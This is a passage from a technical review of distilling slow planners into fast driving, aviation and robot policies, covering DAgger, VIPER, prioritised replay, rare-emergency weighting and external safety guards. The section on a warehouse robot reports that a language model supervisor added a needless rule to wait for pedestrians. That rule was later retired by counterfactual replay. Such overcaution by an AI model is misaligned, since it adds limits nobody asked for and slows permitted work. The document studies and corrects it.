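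where n is the number of recorded trajectories, |Π| is the number of policies the student could learn and R is the largest total reward a trajectory can earn. T does not appear.

This result has conditions too. The planner must be deterministic, and the student must be able to represent its policy exactly. The student must use the same parameters at every time step, so that |Π| does not grow with T. The total reward must stay within a fixed R. If every step can earn a reward of up to 1, R equals T and the shortfall grows linearly, which is still slower than quadratically.

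The proof uses the same fact about first disagreements as the T²ε argument. Since the planner and student visit the same states until they disagree, the probability that they disagree during a run is the same whichever is in control. Training with log loss makes this probability fall in proportion to 1/n, however long the run is. The older result bounds the damage that a given per-step error could do, so the two results do not contradict each other. In experiments with Beam Rider and a simulated walking figure, Foster and colleagues found that longer episodes did not increase the student's shortfall. They also prove that, under their conditions, no method that labels the student's states can do better on every problem.

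Distillation often violates these conditions. A fast student is usually simpler than its planner and may see less, so it may be unable to represent the planner's policy exactly. Foster and colleagues acknowledge that if even the best available student errs at some fixed rate, the guarantee for ordinary cloning again includes that rate multiplied by RT. Planners that search at random are not deterministic either. And because R measures what is at stake, a student can escape the penalty for long tasks and still need an enormous number of recorded trajectories to be safe. If a crash counts as a loss of 10,000 units, the formula requires at least 80,000 × log(2|Π|/δ) trajectories to bring the expected shortfall down to one unit.

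Continuous actions raise a separate problem. A student can copy its teacher's chess move exactly, but it can only approximate a steering angle. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that the error of a smooth, deterministic student can then grow exponentially with T, even in a system where disturbances die out on their own. The proof constructs two systems that look the same in the expert's recordings but need different corrections, so any student that imitates the expert well will destabilise one of them. This is a worst case, and the walking figure also had continuous actions, so the exponential growth need not appear in practice.

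Simchowitz and colleagues also identify remedies that do not involve labelling the student's states. The student can commit to several actions at a time ("action chunking") or draw its actions from a richer probability distribution, and the expert's recordings can cover a wider range of states. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) also recommends chunking and more exploratory recordings. If engineers can push the planner off course while recording it, they can collect examples of recovery before any student exists. That weakens the claim that the planner must label the states the student reaches.

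Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, argue that on-policy labels can reduce the total effort of labelling. Foster and colleagues count whole trajectories, but a planner can label a single state. Li and Zhang's version of DAgger picks one state from each run of the student, labels it and updates the student immediately. They prove that it needs less labelling effort than cloning if C is much smaller than R/u, where C is the effort an on-policy label takes relative to a recorded one. In simulated walking and running, it matched or beat cloning on several tasks with half as many labels, though the gains were smaller on the easier tasks. The advantage again depends on mistakes being easy to repair.

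### Cloning and DAgger compared in driving

Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) compared the methods directly in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*. Their teacher was a small network that had learned by trial and error from the exact positions of vehicles and lanes, while the student had to drive from images. To label a state, the researchers copied the simulation and let the teacher drive from there, which gave the student a path to imitate. They trained one student by cloning, one with DAgger, and one with a self-play version of DAgger in which the student drives every vehicle in the scene. They then adapted all three to camera images and tested them in HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator built from recordings of real streets.

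| Training method | Average driving score | Score in the most extreme scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 18.6 | 4.9 |
| DAgger | 30.1 | 24.3 |
| Self-play DAgger | 33.2 | 24.6 |

DAgger's largest gain came in the most extreme scenes, where other vehicles behave most aggressively. In a separate test in the training simulator, cloning stopped improving after about 100 million steps, while self-play DAgger kept improving. At least in this case, more data from the teacher's own driving could not replace labels on the student's driving.

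### Constrained students

In *From Self-Play RL to Constrained Control* (November 2026), Hartmann and Naghizadeh used DAgger to add safety constraints to driving policies. Their teacher was a fast network trained by trial and error and their student contained a planner, the reverse of the usual arrangement. To build the student, they kept most of the teacher's network and replaced its final layer with model predictive control that plans one second ahead. The network sets targets and costs for this planner, which looks for controls that keep the car between the road edges and outside ellipses drawn around the four nearest road users. The planner can break these limits at a penalty, because sometimes no controls satisfy them all.

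The teacher drove every car for the first 4 million labels, then the students gradually took over until they drove every car from 12 million labels onwards. Hartmann and Naghizadeh trained nine copies of each student, for a small and a large teacher. They also trained students with an ordinary output layer, and students with the built-in planner but no road or collision constraints. The table gives failures (collisions plus departures from the road) per 100 vehicles. Distillation used only maps from CARLA, a driving simulator. The nuPlan scenes come from recorded traffic, and only the teachers had trained on them.

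| Policy | Small, CARLA | Small, nuPlan | Large, CARLA | Large, nuPlan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 24.5 | 18.1 | 5.2 | 3.9 |
| Ordinary student | 22.6 | 20.5 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Student with planner, no constraints | 22.4 | 22.0 | 5.2 | 4.4 |
| Student with planner and constraints | 18.0 | 18.0 | 5.3 | 3.5 |

The ordinary student, trained by distillation alone, was almost indistinguishable from its teacher at the large size. At the small size it failed slightly less often than the teacher on CARLA and more often on nuPlan. DAgger therefore preserved most of the teacher's ability, although the students had the advantage of starting with most of its network. Hartmann and Naghizadeh did not train a student by behaviour cloning, so their results cannot show how much of this success was due to DAgger.

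The last two rows show the effect of the constraints. The constraints cut the small student's failures by about a fifth on both test sets. They also helped the large student on nuPlan, but not on CARLA, where it already drove well. On scenes from Waymo's public dataset, which neither teachers nor students had trained on, they reduced the large student's failures from 5.9 to 4.6. The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the constraints, because the constrained student also used a different scheme for weighting its planner's costs.

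The constraints helped only when the student trained with them. Adding them to a large student after training raised its failures on validation scenes from 4.5 to 30.7 per 100 vehicles. A safeguard like this changes how the student drives and therefore which states it reaches, so the student probably needs labels for those states too.

Each label for the constrained student took 9.6 times as much computing time as one for the ordinary student at the small size, and 8.0 times as much at the large size. Nearly all the extra time was spent on the student's own planner. A full run for the large student still took between two and just over three hours, compared with 11.4 hours to train its teacher.

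Labels would take far longer to compute if the teacher were the slow planner. These students needed 10 to 60 million labels to reach their best performance. De Baecke and colleagues measured an average computation time of 114 milliseconds for their pendulum planner. At that speed, 10 million labels would take 13 days to compute one after another. This is one reason recent driving projects use fast networks as teachers. *OPTED* (2026), for example, labels the student's states with a learned teacher that needs no rendered camera images.

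### When the planner's answer comes too late

On-policy labels help only if the planner chooses good actions in the states the student reaches. Zhong and colleagues checked this for PDM-Lite, a planner that drives almost perfectly on a standard benchmark and often serves as a teacher. They took states from just before the student's collisions and simulated the car following PDM-Lite's label instead. In a significant share of cases, the car still crashed. PDM-Lite responds to a predicted collision mainly by braking hard along its planned route, without checking that braking will be enough.

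Zhong and colleagues gave the planner more options, such as swerving within the permitted lanes, and simulated each one before using it as a label. In one set of runs, they also had the planner take over from the student only when braking alone could no longer prevent a collision but another manoeuvre could. An earlier takeover would have kept the student out of the dangerous states it needed to learn from, and a later one would have left nothing useful to demonstrate. Training on the new data raised SimLingo's success rate from 67% to 73% on familiar types of route and from 55% to 63% on unfamiliar ones. Without the new takeover rule, the success rate on familiar routes was 7.7 points lower.

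### Hazards the student does not cause

DAgger finds the dangerous states that result from the student's own mistakes, but it helps much less with hazards that come from outside. Suppose a mattress falls off a lorry once every million steps, whoever is driving. Ten million steps of the student's driving will contain about ten such events, the same as the planner's would. Each event still has the tiny weight in the pooled data that made emergency braking hard to learn.

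Simulation can make the problem worse. Rowe and colleagues start their scenes from recorded traffic and represent the world as boxes, lane lines and traffic lights. Self-play produces many unusual encounters between vehicles, but never debris or bad weather, which the simulator cannot represent.

DAgger also does not search for informative situations. Foster and colleagues construct a problem with one state that would reveal the expert's whole policy. The expert never goes there, so a student that imitates it has no reason to either. A method that deliberately visits that state learns the policy after a few episodes, while DAgger does no better than cloning. The example is artificial, as they admit, but a driving student that copies a cautious planner will also seldom find out what the planner would do at the limits of tyre grip.

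### Letting an unfinished student act

The early rounds of DAgger put a poor policy in control so that it makes mistakes. Falling off the track is harmless in a racing game, but a similar mistake with a real car or robot could cause damage or injury. Zhong and colleagues trained entirely in simulation, and they list this as a constraint on using their method with real-world data.

They also describe two earlier methods that limit the student's control. In HG-DAgger, a human expert watches and decides when to take over, which is expensive and hard to scale. ThriftyDAgger automates that decision, handing over control when several copies of the policy disagree, a sign that the state is unfamiliar, or when a separate network predicts a high risk of failure. Zhong and colleagues warn that these estimates may be unreliable in dangerous situations unlike any in the training data. Their own rule,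 which simulates the next few moments, first triggered within the two seconds before impact in 65% of simulated collisions. In the rest it triggered earlier or not at all.

Engineers can record the student's states during the day and run a slow planner overnight to label them. But a takeover has to happen immediately, and a planner that is too slow to drive the car is also too slow to take over from the student. Outside simulation, a human or another fast system therefore has to step in.

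## The view that rare, costly states must count for more in training

DAgger's loss weights all errors equally, so some engineers want training to give more weight to states where a wrong action has worse consequences. Their methods differ mainly in how they assign each state a number for how much it matters.

### Weighting a state by what is at stake

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) uses the teacher's scores to decide how much each state counts in training. Its algorithm, VIPER, distils a neural network into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests that ends in an action. Small trees are much easier to check mathematically than networks, but they contain few tests, so those tests should go where they matter most. The teacher's score Q(s,a) estimates the total reward from taking action a in state s and then following the teacher's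 policy. Planners such as UCT and the ACAS X table produce similar scores.

Let V(s) be the score of the teacher's own choice. If the student chooses π(s) instead, that choice costs V(s) − Q(s,π(s)). Bastani and colleagues show that these costs, added up over the states the student visits, equal its whole shortfall:

$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^*) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} V(s_t) - Q(s_t, \pi(s_t))\right]$$

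Each term is the drop in the total the teacher could still reach by taking over. The terms therefore add up to the teacher's expected total at the start minus what the student finally collects.

The exact cost is awkward to minimise, so VIPER uses an upper bound that treats every disagreement as the worst possible one:

$$V(s) - Q(s,\pi(s)) \;\le\; w(s)\cdot \mathbf{1}[\pi(s) \ne \pi^*(s)], \qquad w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

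The bracketed term is the 0–1 loss, and w(s) is the gap in value between the best and worst actions in state s. DAgger's guarantee multiplies every error by u, the harm done by the worst mistake in any state. VIPER's guarantee instead weights each error by w(s), so a student that is accurate in critical states has a good guarantee even if it often errs elsewhere. VIPER follows DAgger's loop, except that before training each new tree it draws examples from the pooled data with probability proportional to w(s).

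A small decision problem shows how the 0–1 loss can lead DAgger to choose the worse student. A player starts at square 0 of a corridor numbered −9 to 9 and has 30 steps. A door below square −8 leads to a reward of 30, and square 9 holds a reward of 29.5. The teacher walks left to −8 and goes through the door. Suppose the student can learn only "always left" or "always right". The left-going student agrees with the teacher on every square except −8, where it walks past the door and gets nothing. The right-going student disagrees on all nine squares from 0 to 8 and collects 29.5. The 0–1 loss is lower for the left-going student, but its exact cost is 30, compared with 0.5 for the right-going student. That 0.5 comes entirely from the last step, because until then the right-going student could still have turned back for the larger reward.

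Bastani and colleagues prove this result for the exact cost, but VIPER's simpler weight would not fix the problem. In the example, an unavailable move, such as going down where there is no door, ends the run with nothing. The worst action therefore loses 30 on every square from −8 to 8, so w(s) is the same on all of them and the weighted loss still prefers the left-going student. Driving is similar, because a car could swerve into oncoming traffic even on a clear road, so the gap between the best and worst actions is large almost everywhere. The weight is more informative in a game like Pong, where a bad move matters little while the ball is moving away.

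In Pong, one of the main tests, the teacher won every game 21–0. The table lists the smallest tree that reached each score margin.

| Score margin | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 (perfect) | 769 | 7,967 |

Bastani and colleagues think VIPER's trees were smaller than DAgger's because VIPER prioritized accuracy in critical states. Later evidence is mixed. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) also describes VIPER's trees as significantly smaller than DAgger's, though not the best possible for their size. But *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that, on the original Atari Pong, trees of equal size performed about equally well with and without VIPER's weighting.

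The weighting can also depend on what other agents do. *MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) trained decision trees for teams, in which one member's mistake may matter only if its teammates act well. It weighted each state by the gap in value between the teacher's action and the worst action, averaged over the other agents' possible actions. In a game where two defenders must cover two targets, this worked better than assuming that the others would act like the teacher. *Making Teams and Influencing Agents* (2025) also found an advantage to weights that take the whole team into account, though the advantage was smaller in a traffic task.

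Weighting training states well does not guarantee that the student handles every critical one. In a simplified Pong, a 31-node VIPER tree scored the maximum in all 50 test games. Bastani and colleagues then used an automated solver to find a losing position. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could oscillate and miss it. They added one test at the top of the tree to force a safer move there, and the solver then proved that the modified tree never loses.

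### Prioritised replay

VIPER needs a teacher that can score every action. Prioritised replay takes its number from the learner's own errors instead. Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015), in *Prioritized Experience Replay*, developed it for DQN, the trial-and-error Atari player, which stores its last million transitions and trains on random samples of them. A transition consists of a state, an action, the reward that followed and the next state. Schaul and colleagues sampled a transition more often when its outcome surprised the network. They measured surprise by the temporal-difference error

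$$\delta = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state and γ, a number slightly below 1, discounts later rewards. The error compares the network's prediction for an action with a better-informed estimate one step later. Transition i then has a priority p, a sampling probability P and an importance weight w:

$$p_i = |\delta_i| + \epsilon, \qquad P(i) = \frac{p_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_k p_k^{\alpha}}, \qquad w_i = \left(\frac{1}{N\,P(i)}\right)^{\beta}$$

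The small constant ε gives every transition some chance of being sampled. Sampling is uniform when α is 0 and follows the priorities more closely as α rises. N is the number of stored transitions. The algorithm rescales the weights w so that the largest is 1, then multiplies each update by its weight. This offsets the extra sampling, fully if β is 1 and not at all if β is 0.

Always replaying the transition with the largest error would be simpler, but the network would train repeatedly on a few transitions and overfit to them and to random noise in the rewards. *Actor Prioritized Experience Replay* (2022) calls overfitting inevitable even when sampling is proportional to the error, which is why α is usually below 1. In one version, Schaul and colleagues set α to 0.6 and gradually raised β from 0.4 to 1.

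Prioritised replay improved DQN's score in 41 of 49 games. The median score rose from 48% to 106%, where 0% is random play and 100% is a human player. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still builds on the same formulas to train language models.

Training examples can be sampled more often when their latest error is larger, and in distillation that error can be the student's disagreement with the planner. Schaul and colleagues tried a supervised version on images of handwritten digits. They removed 99% of the training images of 0 to 4 and tested on a balanced set. A network trained by sampling this way was nearly as accurate as one trained with the loss on the scarce digits multiplied by 100, even though the sampling method used no information about which digits were scarce.

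Prioritised replay ranks examples by the student's error rather than by the harm a mistake would cause. When two steering angles are equally good, the student's choice may keep differing from the planner's, and replay will keep returning to that harmless state. An emergency that the student has learned to handle drops in priority. The algorithm updates an example's priority only when it replays that example, so the stored error may stay low after the student has begun to fail there.

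### Why full correction brings back the average

The importance weights have a consequence that is easy to miss. If β is 1, the expected loss under prioritised sampling is

$$\sum_i P(i)\, w_i\, \ell_i = \sum_i P(i)\,\frac{1}{N\,P(i)}\,\ell_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \ell_i$$

where ℓ is the loss on example i. This is the ordinary average that behaviour cloning minimises. Suppose an engineer samples so that the 100 braking states among the 1,000,000 recorded ones make up 5% of the training examples. The network sees each braking state 500 times as often as under uniform sampling, but full correction multiplies its loss by 1/500. An emergency stop counts for no more than before.

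Fully corrected prioritisation can still make learning faster or less noisy. Schaul and colleagues found that it did better on average than uniform sampling in a few Atari games. It learned more slowly at first than the uncorrected version, but was less likely to settle early on a poor policy.

With partial correction, each example's influence is proportional to P(i) raised to the power 1 − β. The objective then depends on whatever priorities the student's errors happen to produce. A designer who wants rare harms to count for more has to choose the costs deliberately:

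$$L_c(\pi) = \frac{\sum_i c_i\, \ell_i}{\sum_i c_i}$$

Here c is the weight the designer gives to example i. The training program can sample examples in proportion to c and leave the loss unchanged, as VIPER does with w(s), or sample uniformly and multiply each example's loss by c.

### One hundred emergencies with a weight of 526

Suppose the designer wants the 100 braking states to provide 5% of the training signal. Each needs a weight of about 526, because 100 × 526 is 52,600, or about 5% of a total weight of 1,052,500. Student A, which never brakes in an emergency, now has a weighted 0–1 loss of about 0.05. Student B, which makes 1,000 small steering errors, has a loss of about 0.001, so minimising the loss now favours Student B. Weights proportional to the assumed harms would give each braking state a weight of 10,000, and the 100 states would provide about half the signal.

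Weighting does not add new emergencies, however. In a million samples drawn with these weights, each braking state would appear about 500 times. The student could memorise details of those scenes, such as the colour of a stalled lorry, and fail to brake for a different obstacle. The 100 braking states may also come from far fewer separate emergencies. If the planner makes ten decisions a second and each stop lasts two seconds, there are only five. Recording or simulating more varied emergencies would reduce this risk, but increasing the weight would not.

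Large weights also make the gradients noisy. Most uniformly sampled batches of 4,096 states contain no emergency, but when a batch contains one, that state has 11% of the total weight and can sharply shift the network towards fitting that state's peculiarities. The effective sample size, commonly measured as (Σc)²/Σc², falls from 1,000,000 to about 39,000. Sampling emergencies more often avoids the sudden jumps because every batch would then contain about 205 emergency examples, but these would come from the same 100 states, each appearing about twice per batch.

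Excessive caution is a further risk. Suppose the student's camera cannot distinguish a blowing plastic bag from a solid object, and one in 200 such scenes is a real emergency. Let q be that fraction and c the weight on emergencies. With the log loss, the student learns to brake with probability

$$\frac{c\,q}{c\,q + 1 - q}$$

Without extra weight, the student gives braking a probability of 0.5% in these scenes. With a weight of 526, the probability is 73%, so a student that takes its most probable action will brake every time. If a needless stop does 100 units of harm on average because it risks a rear-end collision, always braking does 99.5 units of harm per scene, while never braking does 50. The designer has given extra weight only to scenes where the car must stop. Look-alike scenes where it should keep going need extra weight too.

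### Scoring scenes by difficulty

Real driving logs do not come with labels for the scenes that matter. In the Waymo study *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula*, Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022) trained a separate network to find them. They trained it on simulations that Waymo had already run to test planners under development, including 5,600 cases in which a planner caused a collision or near miss and 80,000 in which it did not. The network uses only the recorded scene to predict how likely a planner is to cause a collision or near miss.

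The researchers used it to score more than five million ten-second recordings of expert driving and sorted them into ten equal groups by difficulty. They then trained driving policies to imitate the expert, mostly on a tenth of the data, and varied how often each group appeared. For one policy, training began with all groups equally likely and gradually shifted towards the hard ones. An adaptive version, modelled on prioritised replay, sampled more often from groups where the policy's recent loss was high. The table shows results from closed-loop tests on 20,000 ordinary scenes. "Any failure" covers collisions, leaving the road and leaving the route.

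| Training data | Collisions (% of scenes) | Any failure (%) | Progress relative to expert (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data | 1.46 | 3.33 | 81.2 |
| Random 10% | 1.50 | 3.28 | 81.1 |
| Easiest 10% | 4.15 | 5.91 | 81.9 |
| Hardest 10% | 1.23 | 3.10 | 78.0 |
| Hardest 1% | 1.39 | 3.66 | 79.4 |
| Gradual shift to hard scenes | 1.25 | 2.92 | 80.5 |
| Adaptive, no correction (β = 0) | 1.06 | 2.88 | 81.2 |
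| Adaptive, partial correction (β = 0.5) | 1.47 | 3.36 | 82.6 |
| Adaptive, full correction (β = 1) | 1.99 | 3.93 | 82.3 |

Ten times as much ordinary data made almost no difference, while a better choice of scenes cut collisions noticeably. The last three rows support the argument about correction. With the same rule for favouring difficult groups, the benefit disappeared as the correction grew. In theory, the fully corrected policy should have performed about as well as the one trained on the random 10%, but it did worse. Noise is a likely reason, because the hardest group filled at least three quarters of the samples, so the other nine groups appeared rarely and with large weights.

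Bronstein and colleagues also added extra emphasis on high losses to fully corrected training. With milder adaptive sampling, a small amount of this emphasis lowered the collision rate from 1.63% to 1.16%, but the largest amount gave a rate of 1.65%.

Too much emphasis on difficult scenes also made driving worse in other ways. The policy trained on the hardest 10% had far fewer collisions in difficult scenes, but it often left the road or the route in easy ones because it had seen too few of them. It also made less progress, possibly because it was too cautious. The policy trained on only the hardest 1% failed more often overall than the one trained on a random sample, as one would expect if it had too few distinct examples.

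The difficulty score does not include severity. A scrape and a fatal crash both count as collisions in its training data, and Bronstein and colleagues suggest adding severity.

### Weighting the dangerous part of a plan

Some driving networks output a planned path, a series of waypoints the car should pass through, and errors matter more at some waypoints than at others. Feng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Road to Portability*, used this idea in PlanKD, a method for distilling a large driving network into a smaller one. Its loss for one scene is a weighted sum of the distances between the student's waypoints and the teacher's. A small auxiliary network sets the weights, and training pushes it to give more weight to waypoints with a higher danger score

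$$\psi_i = \sum_j e^{-\lVert p_i - p_j\rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2}$$

where p_i is the position of waypoint i, p_j is the position of moving obstacle j, and σ sets how quickly the score falls with distance. A further term in the loss keeps the weights from concentrating on a few waypoints.

Feng and colleagues halved the size of a driving network called InterFuser. On ten simulated routes of 100 to 500 metres, a half-size student that imitated the expert without PlanKD had 0.662 collisions per kilometre, a PlanKD student had 0.207 and the full-size teacher had 0.141. PlanKD also selects which of the teacher's internal features to copy, so the researchers removed its components one at a time. Without the danger weights, the student had 0.555 collisions per kilometre. Without the term that spreads the weights out, its overall driving score was slightly lower than with no danger weights at all. This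 was also true, by a wider margin, of a second network called TCP. The routes were too few and too short to produce many collisions, so the exact rates are uncertain.

*BucketKD* (Islam, Ali and colleagues, 2026) argues that distance alone is a poor measure of danger, because a nearby car may be pulling away. The method multiplies the distance score by a second score based on time to collision, which is the distance to an obstacle divided by the closing speed. It also describes the surroundings in more detail, for example by recording whether there are zero, one, a few or many vehicles nearby. The table gives collisions per kilometre for students distilled from TCP, tested on 220 short routes. The BucketKD teacher, with 26.6 million parameters, had 0.594 collisions per kilometre.

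| Student size (parameters) | No distillation | PlanKD | BucketKD without waypoint weighting | Full BucketKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16.6 million | 0.829 | 0.748 | 0.982 | 0.678 |
| 10.3 million | 1.954 | 2.529 | 3.729 | 1.487 |
| 5.4 million | 4.961 | 4.314 | 6.331 | 3.686 |

Removing the waypoint weighting raised collisions at every student size, which is good evidence that the weighting helped. The comparison with PlanKD is weaker evidence, because the two methods used different teachers and BucketKD's teacher had the higher driving score. Even with full BucketKD, the smallest student collided about six times as often as its teacher.

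Neither method solves the problem of rare scenes. The waypoint weights in each scene add up to one, so they only shift emphasis within a path. An emergency still counts for no more than an empty road unless the designer also gives the whole scene more weight.

### Judging a decision by its consequences

Distance and predicted difficulty are only indirect signs that a decision matters. With a simulator, engineers can change the decision and see what happens. Ceder, Freitag and Åkesson did this for a simulated warehouse robot in *Teaching a Tree to Recover* (2026). The robot follows a route using model predictive control and sometimes gets stuck behind an obstacle that is not on its map. A language model, GPT-6 Luna, supervised the robot and chose a recovery, such as waiting, planning a new route or calling a human. Each answer took about 1.5 seconds, so the researchers distilled the answers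 into a decision tree that responds in about six microseconds. The robot checks the tree every two seconds and queries the language model only if no trusted rule applies.

After each run, the researchers checked the recoveries with counterfactual replay, rerunning the simulation with one recovery replaced by "continue" and comparing the outcomes. A recovery had been needed if the robot failed or arrived clearly later without it, unnecessary if the robot arrived at about the same time, and harmful if the robot did clearly better. The researchers retired a rule once ten of its recoveries had proved unnecessary or harmful and no more than about one in ten had proved needed.

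This corrected a case of excessive caution. The language model had given the tree a rule to wait whenever a pedestrian was crossing the robot's route. A simpler check, which tested only whether the robot later made progress, approved the rule because pedestrians usually walk on, letting the robot proceed. Replay showed that the robot would often have arrived sooner without waiting, and all three training runs dropped the rule by the sixth episode.

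| Supervisor | Correct outcomes, 200 training layouts | Waits ordered | Correct outcomes, 100 new layouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten rules | 197 | 148 | 95 |
| Tree, distillation alone | 192 | 517 | 92 |
| Tree, progress check only | 194 | 505 | 92.7 |
| Tree, with counterfactual replay | 198 | 351 | 94.7 |

An outcome was correct if the robot reached its goal, or called a human when there was no way through. Most of the improvement over distillation alone came from layouts where needless waiting used up the time. The gain was smaller on the new layouts, where the handwritten rules did about as well. When Ceder and colleagues repeated single layouts, the tree relearned the retired rule from the language model in two of nine runs.

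This method would need two changes before it could be applied to emergency braking. Ceder and colleagues tested only recoveries that the supervisor had ordered, so their method can find a needless stop but not a missed one. To find missed stops, engineers would have to insert braking where the student had kept driving. The retirement test would also have to account for severity. Suppose a braking rule prevents a crash once in every 50 times it fires and otherwise only delays the car. About 98% of the time, at most one of its first ten labels would be "needed", and the test would retire the rule.

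## The view that rare cases should be guarded outside the fast policy

Weighting and replay are meant to make the student itself produce the rare behaviour. Some engineers would rather accept that a compact student will get some cases wrong and have another component catch its errors. That component can be a store of known exceptions, a program that checks each proposed action, or slower reasoning that takes over when needed.

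Student A never brakes in its 100 emergencies and does 1,000,000 units of harm. Suppose a guard recognises 99 of those emergencies and brakes in time, so that only the one it misses does harm, of 10,000 units. If the guard also brakes needlessly in one of every 10,000 ordinary states, at 100 units of harm each time, that adds about 10,000. The guard then reduces total harm by 98% with no change to the student, though the total is still 20 times the harm done by Student B, which brakes correctly by itself.

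Engineers can test and replace a guard separately from the student, and further training of the student cannot erase the guard. A guard can still disrupt a student's behaviour if the student has not trained with it, as Hartmann and Naghizadeh found when they added constraints to a finished driving policy.

### Storing every error

The most literal version of this idea is the safety net, which Christensen and colleagues built for HCAS and VCAS, simplified open-source versions of ACAS X. HCAS issues turn advisories and VCAS issues climb and descent advisories. Both start from a planner's table of advisories. Building and using a safety net takes four steps:

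1. Engineers train a network to reproduce the table's advisories.
2. They compare the network's advisory with the table's at every grid point.
3. Wherever the two differ, they store that grid point with the table's advisory.
4. In flight, the system rounds the current state to the nearest grid point and looks in the store first. If the point is there, the system issues the stored advisory. Otherwise it uses the network's.

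The combined system therefore agrees with the table at every grid point, however poor the network is, though a worse network needs a larger store. Nobody has to decide which errors matter most, because the store holds fatal and trivial errors in the same way.

The table shows the results of the August 2026 study. The numbers of exceptions follow from the agreement rates. One MiB is about 1.05 MB.

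| | Horizontal (HCAS) | Vertical (VCAS) |
|---|---|---|
| Grid states | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| States where network and table agree | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Stored exceptions | about 7,500 | about 810,000 |
| Size of networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of store | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

An agreement rate of nearly 98% still leaves enough exceptions to take up over 99% of the vertical system. Looking up an advisory took less than 0.05 milliseconds on a desktop processor, and ACAS X needs one only about once a second.

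Christensen and colleagues compare these totals with the 4 GiB or more that they give for an ACAS X table, but that table covers a much larger problem. Their networks output only the best advisory, without scores, so a plain array with one byte per grid state would hold the same information. That array would need about 2.1 MiB for the horizontal system and 35 MiB for the vertical one, less than either safety net. They estimate that a more compact store would shrink the vertical system to about 20 MiB, which is smaller than the array.

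The case for a safety net is stronger for larger tables, provided the network stays accurate. HCAS assumes both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second. Covering the full range of speeds and distances in the ACAS Xu standard would take about 1.2 billion states for each of the 40 horizontal networks, compared with 53,792 now. Even if the error rate stayed the same, each network would have 4.2 million exceptions instead of about 190. Christensen and colleagues therefore present the sizes they report as a demonstration of the method, not an estimate for a certified system.

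### Between the grid points

The guarantee covers only the grid points, and real aircraft are almost never exactly on one. The horizontal grid has points at distances of 2,000 and 3,000 feet but none in between, so the system treats an intruder at 2,450 feet as if it were at 2,000. Bearings are 9 degrees apart, so rounding can shift an intruder's apparent bearing by up to 4.5 degrees, which is about 390 feet sideways at a distance of 5,000 feet.

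Rounding keeps the network from giving an unchecked answer, because the network only receives grid points as inputs. But the correct advisory at the nearest grid point may be wrong for the aircraft's actual position, and comparing the network with the table cannot reveal this. The missing scores are also a limitation, because ACAS Xu needs them to account for sensor uncertainty.

An earlier safety net, from 2021, gave a stronger guarantee because it covered continuous regions, but only for one pair of speeds and one value of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. As Christensen and colleagues describe it, its designers divided the space between grid values into boxes and used formal verification software to check whether every advisory the network could issue in each box was consistent with the table. The store held every box that failed the check or that the software could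 not decide. Covering that one combination alone required 304,000 boxes.

Either kind of safety net guarantees agreement with the table, including where the table is wrong. Both kinds also need a complete specification to compare the network with. No such specification exists for driving, so a car needs a guard that can assess situations its designers never listed.

### Checking a plan by simulating it

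One alternative is to check each plan before carrying it out. *Approximate non-linear model predictive control with safety-augmented neural networks* (Hose, Köhler and colleagues, 2023) applies this check to networks trained to imitate model predictive control. The network outputs a whole sequence of control inputs instead of a single action. A short program simulates the result and accepts the plan if it meets three conditions. Every predicted state must respect the limits, such as the position of a wall. The final state must lie in a region near the goal where a simple controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. The plan must also score no worse on the control objective than a stored backup plan. If the plan fails any test, the machine follows the backup.

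After each step, the program makes a new backup from whichever plan it chose. It drops the input the machine has just used and adds one from the simple controller:

$$\tilde{u} = \big(u_1, \ldots, u_{N-1}, K(x_N)\big)$$

Here x_N is the predicted final state. If the chosen plan was safe, the new backup is safe too, because it follows the same path and then stays in the safe region. A machine that starts with a safe plan therefore always has a safe backup, however badly the network performs.

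Hose and colleagues tested this check on a simulated quadcopter flying near a wall. The quadcopter stayed within its limits in 84.8% of runs with the network alone and in all runs with the check. In one run with the network alone, it flew safely for 0.6 seconds and crashed 0.3 seconds later. With the check, it followed its backup for three steps and avoided the wall. It used the backup 8.16% of the time. Each decision took about 0.2 milliseconds, thousands of times less than running the planner, because checking a plan requires one simulation and finding the best plan requires many.

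The guard should not be so strict that it rejects good plans. Clement, Farsang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations*, found that requiring a plan's cost to be no higher than the backup's rejected most of their network's plans for a robot arm, often over small differences. Allowing a slightly higher cost, with a margin that shrinks as the arm nears its goal, raised the share of accepted plans from 4.4% to 97.1%. In their four simulated tasks, the networks broke a limit in 0.6–7.0% of runs without the guard and in none with it.

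That perfect record is weak evidence of how the network handles surprises, because in the main tests the machine started with a good plan and behaved exactly as the simulation predicted. Following that first plan without further input from the network also succeeded in every run. The network was more useful when the first plan was poor. On the robot arm, following a poor plan led to a cost 71% higher than using the planner throughout, while letting the network replan cut the excess to 5%.

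The guarantee also holds only if the program has the machine's exact state and accounts for every obstacle. If a mattress falls onto the road, a backup computed a moment earlier may lead into it. When neither the new plan nor the backup is safe, Clement and colleagues' program runs the full planner once. This never happened in their tests. For the robot arm, the planner took 35 milliseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 270 milliseconds, so it could miss the deadline in an emergency.

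### Waymo's validation layer

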